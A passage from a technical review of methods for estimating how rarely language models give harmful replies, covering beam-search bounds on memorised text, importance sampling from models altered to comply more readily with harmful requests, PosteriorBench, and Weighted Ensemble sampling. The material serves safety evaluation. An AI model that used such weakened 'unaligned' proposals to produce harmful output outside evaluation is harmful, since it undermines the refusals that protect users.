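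There are too many such near-copies to check them all. Even with at most two replacements and no other edits, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{12}$ of them. The researchers use beam search, keeping the 20 most probable partial texts at each step and up to 800 finished ones at the end. Under top-k sampling with $k = 40$, the total probability of the near-copies among these finished texts is a guaranteed lower bound on the total for all such near-copies. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, whereas reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 by plain sampling takes about 100,000 samples.

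Beam search works well here because a 50-token text with a probability of at least 0.001 must have a geometric mean probability of at least about 0.87 per token. At most nine of its tokens can differ from the model's top choice, since each such token has a probability of at most 1/2 and $2^{-10}$ is below 0.001. Such a text is likely to stay among the 20 most probable throughout the search. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an older Llama model produced the exact text with probability 0.143, and the bound for near-copies was 0.716. For another passage and model, the bound was 89 percent of the value that Cooper and colleagues estimated from 10,000 samples.

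With Llama 2 70B, counting near-copies also brought 1,606 more passages of the novel to a probability of at least 0.001. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had probability 0 under top-k sampling. Models from another family produced almost no near-copies in a control test on Wikipedia text newer than their training data.

This success doesn't extend to harmful replies in general, because dangerous advice can take many forms that share few tokens, and nobody has a list of reference texts to search around. Even for near-copies, the upper bound from the same search is often loose, so Cooper and colleagues rely on the lower bound.

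### Multiplying an exact probability by a sampled one

When harm usually follows a particular opening, a simple combination of exact calculation and sampling gives a useful bound. For any prefix $u$, the harmful completions that begin with $u$ are a subset of all harmful completions. Therefore

$$P(\text{harm}) \ge P(\text{harm and the output begins with } u) = P(u)\,P(\text{harm} \mid u).$$

The probability that the model starts with $u$ is an exact product of next-token probabilities. To estimate the probability of harm given $u$, one forces the model to start with $u$, lets it continue normally many times and measures the fraction of completions that are harmful. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a lower bound on the total probability of harm. In the toy model, the bound for "Sure" is $0.001 \times 0.6 = 0.0006$, compared with a true probability of 0.0006999.

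The evaluator has to estimate the 0.6 from samples. If 60 of 100 completions that begin with "Sure" are harmful, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the second factor runs from about 0.497 to 0.697. The lower bound of 0.0005 on $P(\text{harm})$ then holds only with the confidence of the interval's lower limit, even though the first factor is exact. An evaluator who picks "Sure" because it led to harm in an earlier sample also has to draw new completions for the second factor, or the estimate will tend to be too high.

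Still, the relative standard error of the product is about 8 percent after 100 completions. Plain sampling would need about 214,000 completions to estimate the total probability of harm as precisely.

The judge's false positives also matter less. If the judge flags 0.1 percent of harmless replies, plain sampling overestimates the toy model's probability of harm by about 0.001, more than the probability itself. In the product, the same errors add less than $0.001 \times 0.001 = 10^{-6}$.

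Other openings can only add to the bound. For prefixes $u_1, \dots, u_m$, none of which extends another,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(u_i)\,P(\text{harm} \mid u_i) \;\le\; P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} P(u_i)\,P(\text{harm} \mid u_i) + 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{m} P(u_i).$$

Examining only "Sure" leaves 0.999 of the probability unexamined, so the upper bound is nearly 1. Including "No" adds the missing 0.0000999 to the probability of harm and leaves nothing unexamined, but harm after "No" is so rare that estimating it by sampling is slow. If 10,000 completions after "No" are all harmless, the probability of harm after "No" is at most about 0.0003, with 95 percent confidence. Combined with the upper limit of 0.697 for "Sure", this puts the total probability of harm below about 0.001, with at least 92.5 percent confidence that both limits hold.

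### Why unresolved mass prevents proof that harm is rare

The sound upper bound on harm is $H + U$, so it can't be lower than the unresolved mass $U$. If a search leaves 0.1 of the probability unresolved, the bound is at least 0.1, even if every completion the search classified was harmless. That is at least 100,000 times too high to prove that harm is below $10^{-6}$. To prove that, the search would have to classify more than 99.9999 percent of the probability as harmless.

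Results for Qwen3-4B show how slowly the unresolved mass shrinks as the tolerance falls.

| Tolerance | Secure code: model runs | Secure code: unresolved mass | Toxicity: model runs | Toxicity: unresolved mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 219 | 0.393 | 82 | 0.268 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 1,161 | 0.247 | 561 | 0.224 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 6,126 | 0.153 | 4,068 | 0.178 |

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance took five to seven times as many model runs, yet on toxicity it removed only about a fifth of the unresolved mass. Some of this mass comes from unlikely tokens that the program discards to keep the tree small. In the main experiments, discarded tokens alone accounted for about 0.02 of the probability on both tasks, which is too much to allow a bound as low as $10^{-6}$.

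A deeper reason is that a harmless prefix can still turn harmful, so the search has to follow it to the end of every completion. If a harmful prefix stays harmful, however, one verdict can resolve all its continuations. Refusals need especially long searches because a model can word them in so many ways. In the test of reasoning models, only 1 of the 301 Qwen traces that decided to refuse led to an answer that the program could prove safe, even at the lenient threshold of 10 percent.

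A 100-token refusal with a geometric mean probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability of about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. If no harmless completion is more probable, a search needs to find about five billion of them to reduce the unresolved mass to $10^{-6}$.

Decoding settings that concentrate probability on fewer texts make harm easier to bound. With temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20, the average unresolved mass for Qwen3-4B fell to 0.011 on code and 0.036 on toxicity, using about 300 model runs per prompt. These bounds apply only to a system that uses those settings, and they are still far above one in a million.

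If statistical confidence is enough, the evaluator can sample only from the unresolved part. Suppose a search has classified 90 percent of the probability as harmless and found no harm. The evaluator then picks unresolved prefixes at random in proportion to their probabilities and lets the model finish them. If 300,000 such completions are all harmless, the probability of harm within the unresolved part is at most about $10^{-5}$ with 95 percent confidence, so the overall probability of harm is at most about a tenth of that, $10^{-6}$. Plain sampling would need three million harmless completions, ten times as many, for the same bound.

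## Sampling from an altered model and correcting the weights

When one completion in a million is harmful, plain sampling draws almost only harmless ones. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, the proposal, in which harmful completions are more common, and weights each draw to correct for the change. For a language model, the proposal is usually an altered copy of the same model.

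### Why the weighted average is right

Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original model produces the complete output $y$, let $Q(y)$ be its probability under the proposal, and let $\mu$ be the probability of harm under the original model. If the proposal can produce every harmful completion that the original can, we may multiply and divide each harmful term by $Q(y)$:

$$\mu = \sum_y P(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y).$$

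The last sum is the average of $w(y)\,h(y)$ over completions drawn from the proposal, where $w(y) = P(y)/Q(y)$ is the weight. The estimate from $n$ independent draws,

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,h(y_i),$$

therefore equals $\mu$ on average. Harmless draws contribute nothing. A harmful completion that the proposal produces 500 times as often as the original does counts for 1/500 each time it appears.

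The weights don't have to be estimated, because the chain rule gives both probabilities exactly. A weight is a product of one ratio per token, including the end-of-sequence token:

$$w(y) = \prod_{t} \frac{p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1})}{q(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1})}.$$

To compute the weight, the evaluator runs both models over the sampled text. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a weighted draw took only 10 to 14 percent longer than a plain one. The probabilities in the numerator must account for the temperature and truncation of the system under study. If the proposal uses top-p or top-k, it may never produce some harmful completions, and the estimate then converges to a value below $\mu$. Numerical differences between the programs that generate and score the text also introduce a multiplicative error into the weight.

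Angell and colleagues point out that this method can handle hidden reasoning without a sum over traces, by treating the trace and the answer as a single output with one weight. In a conversation, if the same simulated user replies to both models, the probabilities of the user's messages cancel in the ratio. Angell and colleagues propose both extensions but test only single replies from models that don't reason first.

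### Variance and the ideal proposal

The variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_y \frac{P(y)^2}{Q(y)}\,h(y) - \mu^2\right).$$

The variance is zero for one proposal, $Q^*(y) = P(y)\,h(y)/\mu$, the original model's distribution restricted to harmful completions. Every weight then equals $\mu$, so a single draw gives the exact answer. This is the harmful-only model discussed earlier, which nobody can build directly because its next-token probabilities depend on continuation values. But it shows that a good proposal raises the probability of every harmful completion by the same factor.

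Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts. Let $r$ be the share of the proposal's draws that are harmful, and let $P_H$ and $Q_H$ be the distributions of harmful completions under the original model and the proposal. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right], \qquad 1 + \chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{P_H(y)^2}{Q_H(y)}.$$

The first part is small when harm is common under the proposal. The second is small when the proposal produces the different harmful completions in the right proportions, and it is zero when $Q_H = P_H$.

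### The toy model with "Sure" half the time

The original toy model opens with "Sure" with probability 0.001. Suppose the proposal does so with probability 0.5 and then continues exactly as the original would. Completions that begin with "Sure" have weight $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, and those that begin with "No" have weight $0.999/0.5 = 1.998$. The average of the estimate is

$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.002 + 0.5 \times 0.0001 \times 1.998 = 0.0006999,$$

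which is correct. The harmful share of the draws has risen from 0.07 percent to 30 percent, so one might expect an enormous saving. In fact, the variance falls only by a factor of 3.5. Harmful completions that begin with "No" are now half as common as before, and each of them counts 999 times as much as a harmful "Sure".

| Proposal | Harmful share of draws | Weight after "Sure" | Weight of harmful "No" | Reduction in variance |
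|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.07% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Sure" with probability 0.5 | 30% | 0.002 | 1.998 | 3.5 |
| "Sure" with probability 0.072 | 4.3% | 0.0139 | 1.076 | 6.1 |
| "Sure" with probability 0.5, and harm after "No" raised to 0.1 | 35% | 0.002 | 0.001998 | 770 |
| Ideal | 100% | 0.0006999 | 0.0006999 | unlimited |

The third row shows the best proposal that changes only the first token. It produces harmful completions far less often than the proposal in the second row but estimates the probability better. To do much better still, a proposal has to make both kinds of harmful completion common, as the one in the fourth row does. That row assumes the proposal raises the probability of every harmful continuation of "No" by the same factor.

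The large weights can also magnify the judge's mistakes. If the judge flags one harmless reply in 1,000, then 1,000 draws from the second row's proposal include at least one wrongly flagged "No" about 39 percent of the time. Each one adds 0.002, nearly three times the true value, to the estimate. An evaluator can limit this problem by having people check the flagged completions with the largest weights.

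### Estimates that are too low and look stable

Suppose an evaluator takes 1,000 draws from the second row's proposal. About 300 will be harmful completions that begin with "Sure". The expected number of harmful completions that begin with "No" is 0.05.

| Harmful "No" completions | Probability | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 0.0026 |
| 2 or more | 0.1% | at least 0.0046 |

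The usual estimate is 14 percent too low. Its standard error, calculated from the draws, is only about 0.00003, so the true value is more than three of these standard errors away. As with rare reasoning traces, occasional large overestimates make the estimate correct on average. An evaluator would need about 60,000 draws for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one harmful "No", twice as many as with the original model.

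The error here is modest because the missing form accounts for only a seventh of the harm. If it accounted for 99 percent, the usual estimate would be 100 times too low and would look just as stable.

A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. For $k$ harmful draws with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, the effective share is

$$\frac{(w_1 + \cdots + w_k)^2}{k\,(w_1^2 + \cdots + w_k^2)}.$$

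This share equals 1 when all the weights are the same and $1/k$ when one weight dominates. In the usual toy sample, all 300 harmful draws have weight 0.002, so the share is 1. Yang and colleagues note that the share can stay high even when forms of the event missing from the sample make the true $\chi^2$ arbitrarily large. The large weights that would reveal the problem belong to completions that the proposal rarely produces.

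Large overestimates are less of a concern. The estimate is never negative and its average is at most $\mu$, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $20\mu$ at most 5 percent of the time. Dividing an estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound on the probability of harm with at least 95 percent confidence, but no comparable rule gives an upper bound. The lower bound holds however badly the proposal covers the harmful completions, as long as the evaluator fixed the proposal before drawing samples.

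### How weights grow with length

Since a weight is a product of one ratio per token, small differences between the models add up over a long text. Suppose that harmful completions contain many choices between two wordings that don't affect the harm. The original model picks each wording with probability 1/2, while the proposal picks one with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. One choice multiplies the average squared weight by

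$$0.6\left(\frac{0.5}{0.6}\right)^2 + 0.4\left(\frac{0.5}{0.4}\right)^2 \approx 1.042,$$

and the number of draws needed grows by roughly the same factor.

| Choices | Average weight | Typical weight (geometric mean) | Factor in draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.13 | 59 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.00004 | 730 million |

These are the weights from the wording alone. Their average is always 1, but with 500 choices nearly every draw has a weight far below 1, and a few extremely rare draws have weights large enough to raise the average to 1. A sample of ordinary size would again give a much too low estimate.

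One remedy is to sample only the first part of the text from the altered model and the rest from the original, which makes all later ratios exactly 1. Angell and colleagues include this option. It works well if the opening largely determines whether the reply will be harmful, but it does not increase how often the samples contain harm that depends on later text.

Another remedy is to mix some of the original model into the proposal, and it matters greatly how one does this. Angell and colleagues mix at every token. With a share $\alpha$ of the original model, the next-token probabilities are

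$$q_{\text{mix}}(v \mid y) = (1-\alpha)\,q(v \mid y) + \alpha\,p(v \mid y) \ge \alpha\,p(v \mid y).$$

Each ratio $p/q_{\text{mix}}$ is thus at most $1/\alpha$, but over $T$ tokens this limits the weight only to $\alpha^{-T}$. One can instead mix whole completions. Before generating anything, the evaluator picks the original model with probability $\alpha$ and the altered one otherwise, and the chosen model writes the entire text. Then

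$$Q_{\text{mix}}(y) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(y) + \alpha\,P(y) \ge \alpha\,P(y),$$

and no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$ at any length.

| Share of the original model | Limit when mixing at each of 100 tokens | Limit when mixing whole completions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10^{100}$ | 10 |
| 0.5 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 2 |
| 0.9 | 38,000 | 1.1 |

The limits for token-level mixing are worst cases, and actual weights can be far smaller. Whole-completion mixing guarantees that the average squared weight, counting harmless draws as zero, is at most $\mu/\alpha$. For a rare event, the variance is therefore at most about $1/\alpha$ times that of plain sampling. With $\alpha = 0.1$, even a poor proposal needs at most about ten times as many draws as plain sampling for the same precision. The evaluator can still miss a form of harm. If the altered model never produces that form, 10,000 draws from this mixture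 find it no more often than 1,000 plain draws would.

### Harmful replies near one in 10,000

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. They alter each of the five models so that it complies more readily. They use a tenth of the requests to choose how much to alter the model and how much mixing to use, picking the values that seem to bring the proposal closest to the ideal one. They then use that proposal for every request to the model. They compare estimates from 1,000 weighted draws per request with the fraction of harmful replies in 10,000 plain draws.

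For most requests, the two estimates agree well. The method reportedly needs 10 to 20 times fewer draws, with 1,000 or 500 weighted draws matching 10,000 plain ones. Five hundred weighted draws are enough to estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$, and they gave a nonzero estimated probability of harm for more requests than 1,000 plain draws did.

A second experiment tested two models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, using 20 innocuous but leading questions for each behavior. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer of the two behaviors.

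The reference values are least reliable when harmful replies are rare, which is when the method is most useful. An estimate of $10^{-4}$ from 10,000 plain draws is based on a single harmful reply, so agreement with it shows at best that the weighted estimate has roughly the right order of magnitude.

Angell and colleagues also leave out requests for which plain sampling produced no harmful reply. In their repeated-sampling experiment, that was most of the requests for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B. Leaving them out distorts the comparison near the limit of what plain sampling can detect. A request with a true probability of $10^{-5}$ has about a 10 percent chance of producing a harmful reply in 10,000 draws. It enters the comparison only if it produces one, and its reference value is then at least ten times too high. A correct weighted estimate would therefore look too low.

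Some of the published estimates are far too low to check against the references, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for a request to Phi-4. The 200,000-fold difference between two wordings of the same request, described in the first section, also depends on an estimate below $10^{-6}$. If the proposal missed a common form of harm for the original wording, the true difference is smaller. For the more dangerous wordings, the estimates broadly matched the harmful share of 200 plain replies, but those probabilities are high enough to measure by plain sampling.

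### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

Testing importance sampling on much rarer events requires events whose probabilities are known by other means. Yang and colleagues use 319 such events, mostly harmless, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. In 246 cases, the event is a given token appearing somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. In 63, the event is a simple classifier rating the text as profane, and the threshold varies. The other ten require three given words to appear, in a fixed order or in any order.

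For a single token $v$, the exact next-token probabilities provide an accurate reference. The token can appear for the first time at only one position, so

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} p(v \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1})\,\mathbf{1}\{v \text{ has not appeared yet}\}\right],$$

where the average is over ordinary completions and $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the same Rao–Blackwell idea that averages exact probabilities over reasoning traces. Every completion contributes a positive amount even if $v$ never appears, and one set of completions serves for the whole vocabulary. About a million completions were enough to estimate that GPT-2 writes "ThumbnailImage" within 50 tokens of "Once upon a time" with probability $3.97 \times 10^{-9}$, with a relative standard error of 0.74 percent. Plain sampling would need about 25 billion completions for an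 error of 10 percent.

The method under test, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often while limiting how far the copy departs from the original, then uses the copy as the proposal. The table shows how many draws each method needs for 95 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference. The last column counts computing time for both training the proposal and sampling, and a value below 1 means plain sampling was faster.

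| Event on GPT-2 | Probability | Plain draws | Weighted draws | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, within 10 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 |
| One token, within 50 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order, within 10 | $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order, within 10 | $3.72 \times 10^{-6}$ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |
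| "the", "was", "people" in any order, within 10 | $5.05 \times 10^{-4}$ | 5,927 | 384 | 0.09 |

The first two rows are geometric means over ten tokens each. Across all 80 single-token tests with probabilities below $10^{-7}$, the median reduction in computing time was 5,670-fold. For the common event in the last row, training the proposal took far longer than sampling directly from the original model. Events that can happen in any order were harder than ordered ones, as expected if the proposal has to cover more forms. Gemma-2 also needed more weighted draws than GPT-2, about 1,445 compared with 349 for single tokens in the same range of probabilities.

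A factor of ten is a loose standard. With only 128 weighted draws, one estimate in 20 was typically wrong by a factor of more than about 15 for GPT-2 tokens with probabilities below $10^{-7}$. The savings shrank as Yang and colleagues required more accuracy, and their comparison stops at a factor of about three because checking plain sampling beyond that would have taken too much computation.

The single-token events are also unusually favorable. Training the proposal requires a graded signal of how close a text is to the event, and the token's own probability is nearly ideal for this. A harmful reply has no equally reliable signal. In one small test, a proposal trained to produce the token "connect" was most accurate when the event was the appearance of that token. The error grew when the event also included texts with other tokens instead, because the proposal had learned only one way for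 the event to happen.

The reference calculation gives a better answer for these tokens using only ordinary completions and exact next-token probabilities, so they don't require an altered model. The results are useful evidence that weighted estimates can work at $10^{-9}$ under good conditions, but they don't show how well the method would estimate the probability of harm.

### Does the proposal produce the right kind of harm?

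A more direct test is to compare the proposal's harmful completions with the original model's. Xun and colleagues make this comparison in their benchmark, PosteriorBench, using the billion responses they drew from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The benchmark has 21 tasks, each pairing one of 20 user prompts with one of seven behaviors, such as swearing, mentioning ChatGPT or including a Chinese character. The probability of the behavior ranges from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$ across tasks. For each task, 250 responses that show the behavior serve as references, which the methods cannot access.

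Two measures compare the distributions $P_H$ and $Q_H$ of responses that show the behavior. Both are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which average the logarithm of a probability ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_H \,\|\, Q_H) = \sum_y P_H(y)\ln\frac{P_H(y)}{Q_H(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q_H \,\|\, P_H) = \sum_y Q_H(y)\ln\frac{Q_H(y)}{P_H(y)}.$$

The first, or forward, divergence is large if the proposal rarely produces responses that are typical of the original model. The second, or reverse, divergence is large if the proposal produces responses that the original would hardly ever produce. Both are 0 for a perfect match. In the toy model, one harmful completion in seven begins with "No", but only one in 6,000 does under the proposal that produces "Sure" half the time. The forward divergence is 0.83 and the reverse divergence is 0.15. The reverse divergence is lower because nearly everything the proposal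 produces is realistic, even though it rarely produces the harmful completions that begin with "No".

The benchmark requires that at least 10 percent of a proposal's responses show the behavior and that generating each one takes at most twice as much compute as an ordinary response. Xun and colleagues then measure how the divergences fall as a method uses more inferences to build its proposal, where one inference is roughly one generated or scored response.

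No method produced a faithful proposal with little compute. Methods that add instructions to the prompt or alter the model without training it improved little beyond about 100,000 inferences, and their divergences stayed high. For one swearing task, the best single prompt had divergences of about 25 in both directions, so the probabilities were typically wrong by a factor of tens of billions. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples of the behavior kept improving and caught up after about a million inferences. But finding those examples requires plain sampling, which takes the compute that a proposal is meant to save. Several more elaborate training methods from earlier work did no better with the same compute.

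The method of Angell and colleagues, adapted to the benchmark, reached the required 10 percent on 12 tasks and failed on the other nine. Success depended more on the behavior than on its rarity. The method always worked for swearing and never for mentions of ChatGPT. These results are weak evidence about its accuracy for harmful requests, where the alteration targets a model's tendency to refuse. The benchmark did not test Iterative Unalignment, which needs a graded signal rather than the yes-or-no label the benchmark provides.

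Combining distributions by choosing one of up to 16 prompts at random for each response lowered the forward divergence compared with using the best prompt alone, while the reverse divergence stayed about the same. Mixing in the original model at each token, or letting it finish the response, lowered both divergences on average for every method the researchers tried it with.

### From divergences to errors in the estimate

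The forward divergence indicates how many draws an estimate needs. Xun and colleagues cite a theorem by Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis according to which, under mild conditions, the number is about

$$\frac{e^{\mathrm{KL}(P_H \| Q_H)}}{r},$$

and a smaller sample will probably give an estimate that is too low. With a harmful share $r$ of 0.1 and a divergence of 3, this is about 200 draws. With a divergence of 25, it is 700 billion.

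The benchmark results fit this prediction and are the clearest experimental support for the claim that poor proposals tend to give false reassurance. Each proposal that met the 10 percent requirement supplied 960 draws for an estimate. By the formula, 1,394 of these proposals needed fewer than 960 draws, and their median estimate was 7 percent too low. The other 3,574 mostly underestimated the probability, and the more draws a proposal needed, the lower its estimate was.

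A small forward divergence still doesn't guarantee a small variance, because the divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $P_H/Q_H$, while $\chi^2$ averages the ratio itself. Suppose the proposal makes 1 percent of the original model's harmful completions too rare by a factor of 22,000. This adds only about 0.1 to the forward divergence but 220 to $\chi^2$.

Even the better methods gave poor estimates. The two best prompt-based ones were wrong by a factor of 20 to 90 on average. Fine-tuning was wrong by a factor of about four when it used the most inferences, about four million. Four million plain draws would contain about 40 examples of a behavior with probability $10^{-5}$ and give a relative standard error of 16 percent. Plain sampling is therefore more accurate for the same number of inferences if the goal is only to estimate the probability of one of these behaviors. A proposal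 has other uses, such as producing examples to study, and it could be worthwhile for rarer events if a method didn't need to find genuine examples first.

### Longer replies, larger models and less obvious behaviors

Responses in the main benchmark have at most 50 tokens, the model has only 0.8 billion parameters, and a regular expression (a fixed text pattern) identifies each behavior without error. The main tasks involve no hidden reasoning, tools or fallible judge. Weights vary more for longer texts, and harm can take many more forms than the appearance of a given word.

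Xun and colleagues ran a few smaller tests beyond these limits. On two models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, they tried only methods that require no training, and the divergences were still high. They also had language models judge whether full replies from the small model, up to 2,048 tokens long, encouraged the user to commit suicide or claimed to have a physical body. Every method did worse than on the main tasks, although these behaviors were not especially rare, with probabilities of 0.00022 and 0.00086. Even an explicit instruction never raised the rate of encouraging suicide to the required 10 percent. Fine-tuning did, but only after the model had begun to memorize its training examples.

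Those two tests had only 64 reference replies each, from 3.4 million draws. Collecting 250 reference replies for a harm with probability $10^{-6}$ would take about 250 million plain draws for a single prompt, and a judge would have to assess every one.

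## Branching and regenerating from partial completions

An evaluator can also look for rare harmful completions without altering the model. The original model generates every token, and the evaluator chooses which partial completions to continue and how many times. The simplest method of this kind, called splitting, divides the path to a rare event into stages that are each fairly common.

### A chain of six stages

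Suppose that a harmful completion has to pass through six stages in order, and that a completion at one stage reaches the next with probability 0.1. The probability of harm is then $0.1^6 = 10^{-6}$. If $A_k$ is the event that a completion reaches stage $k$,

$$P(A_6) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1) \cdots P(A_6 \mid A_5).$$

Of a million plain completions, about 100,000 reach the first stage, but on average only one reaches the last. With splitting, the evaluator starts 1,000 completions, and about 100 reach the first stage. The evaluator makes about ten copies of each and lets the model continue every copy independently. About 100 of these 1,000 copies reach the second stage, and the evaluator repeats the process for the remaining stages. The estimate is the product of the six observed fractions.

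Each fraction has a relative variance of $0.9/(0.1 \times 1{,}000) = 0.009$. The six variances add up to about 0.054, so the relative standard error is about 23 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent takes about 5,400 runs per stage. If the stages are equally long, these runs produce as much text as 5,400 full completions, while plain sampling needs 100 million completions for the same error.

This calculation assumes that all completions at a stage are equally likely to lead to harm. Suppose instead that one in 100 of those at the first stage leads to nearly all the later harm. The sample of 100 then contains one such completion on average, but often none or two. The estimate therefore has a relative standard error of about 100 percent, and making more copies at later stages can't reduce it.

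In practice, the stages are usually thresholds on a numerical score. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe an adaptive version that chooses each threshold from the observed scores, discards the samples below the threshold and copies the rest. It then randomly varies the copies so they don't stay identical. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of product, with increasingly severe events as the stages.

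The product is correct only if every harmful completion passes through every stage. In the toy model from the first section, a stage that requires the reply to open with "Sure" would exclude harmful replies that begin with "No", and the product would be 0.0006 instead of 0.0006999.

### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Weighted Ensemble sampling avoids this loss because it keeps some of the unpromising prefixes too. Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced it in 1996 for simulations of proteins binding to each other, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt it to text. The method maintains $N$ partial completions, each with an initial weight of $1/N$, and repeats three steps:

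1. **Propagate:** the original model extends every partial completion by a set number of tokens. The weights stay the same.
2. **Group:** the program sorts the partial completions into groups whose members should have similar chances of ending in the event.
3. **Resample:** the program gives each occupied group about the same number of places. It fills them by drawing members of the group in proportion to their weights, possibly picking the same one several times, and divides the group's total weight equally among the copies.

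The resampling stops before the final stretch of text. The estimate is the total weight of the finished completions that show the event.

Suppose there are ten partial completions with weight 0.1 each, and only one looks promising. The promising and unpromising groups each get five places. Each unpromising copy now has weight $0.9/5 = 0.18$ and each promising copy has weight $0.1/5 = 0.02$, so the total weight is still 1. If two of the promising copies turn out harmful and no others do, the estimate is 0.04.

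The estimate is unbiased for any grouping. To see why, let $g(y)$ be the continuation value of a prefix, its probability of ending in harm, and let

$$S = \sum_i w_i\, g(y_i)$$

be the total over the current partial completions. Propagation leaves $S$ unchanged on average because a prefix's continuation value is the average of the values after its possible next tokens. For resampling, consider a group $b$ with total weight $W_b$ and $n_b$ places. Its average contribution afterwards is

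$$n_b \cdot \frac{W_b}{n_b} \sum_{i \in b} \frac{w_i}{W_b}\, g(y_i) = \sum_{i \in b} w_i\, g(y_i),$$

the same as before. At the start, $S$ is the probability of harm, and at the end it is the estimate, so the two are equal on average. The proof needs no knowledge of $g$. The groups can even change from one checkpoint to the next, provided that the program bases them only on what it has generated so far and gives every occupied group at least one place.

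### How the groups affect the variance

A poor grouping makes the estimate less precise. Resampling adds a variance of

$$\sum_b \frac{W_b^2}{n_b}\, V_b,$$

where $V_b$ is the weighted variance of the continuation values within group $b$. If all members of each group have the same continuation value, resampling adds nothing. The groups therefore don't need to estimate continuation values, but they do need to separate prefixes whose values differ.

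Propagation adds variance too, because the next tokens may raise or lower a prefix's prospects. For large $N$, Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is about $\sigma^2/N$, with

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{\text{checkpoints } k}\;\sum_{\text{groups } b} (V_{kb} + D_{kb})\,\frac{m_{kb}^2}{a_{kb}}.$$

Here $m_{kb}$ is the probability of group $b$ at checkpoint $k$ under the original model, and $a_{kb}$ is its share of the places. $V_{kb}$ is again the variance within the group, and $D_{kb}$ is the average variance in continuation value that the next stretch of text introduces. At the start there is one group and $V$ is 0. If $\mu$ is the probability of harm, plain sampling has $\mu(1-\mu)$ in place of $\sigma^2$. The gain over plain sampling is therefore $\mu(1-\mu)/\sigma^2$.

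In the toy model, grouping by the first token makes every $V$ zero. With half the places given to each group, the formula still gives a gain of only 1.25, and no other division raises it above 1.5. Weighted Ensemble can copy a "Sure" only after the model has produced one, which happens once in 1,000 draws. In the six-stage chain, no step is rarer than one in ten. The method is therefore better suited to harm that develops gradually than to harm that depends on one improbable token.

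### Toxic stories and harmful requests

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on a 33-million-parameter TinyStories model, which writes simple children's stories. They estimated the probability that a classifier would give a story a high toxicity score. Early in a story there may be nothing toxic to score, so their preferred version groups prefixes by the model's internal activations at first and switches to the toxicity score later. The table gives results for one prompt, in units of $10^{-5}$, with 14,336 samples per estimate. A reference run of about a million plain samples gave $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$.

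| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one estimate | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, last token's activations, then score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 1.01 |
| Weighted Ensemble, averaged activations, then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
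| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.47 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.63 |

Liu and colleagues don't report gains for the last two methods, so the values shown come from the formula behind their other figures. By this measure, both methods did worse than plain sampling, and so did Weighted Ensemble when the groups were uninformative.

The best version, one of several that the researchers tried, only halved the number of samples needed. A single estimate still had a standard deviation 1.6 times the true probability. The paper emphasizes that the versions that used activations gave average estimates within 1 to 4 percent of the reference. Agreement that close is partly luck, because the reference comes from about 13 toxic stories and has a relative standard error of 28 percent.

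The method was much better than plain sampling at finding toxic stories. With averaged activations, about 77 percent of its final stories were toxic, while plain sampling with the same budget would find none 84 percent of the time. The precision of the estimate improved much less, because many of the final stories continue the same few prefixes and their outcomes are therefore correlated.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate and five repetitions.

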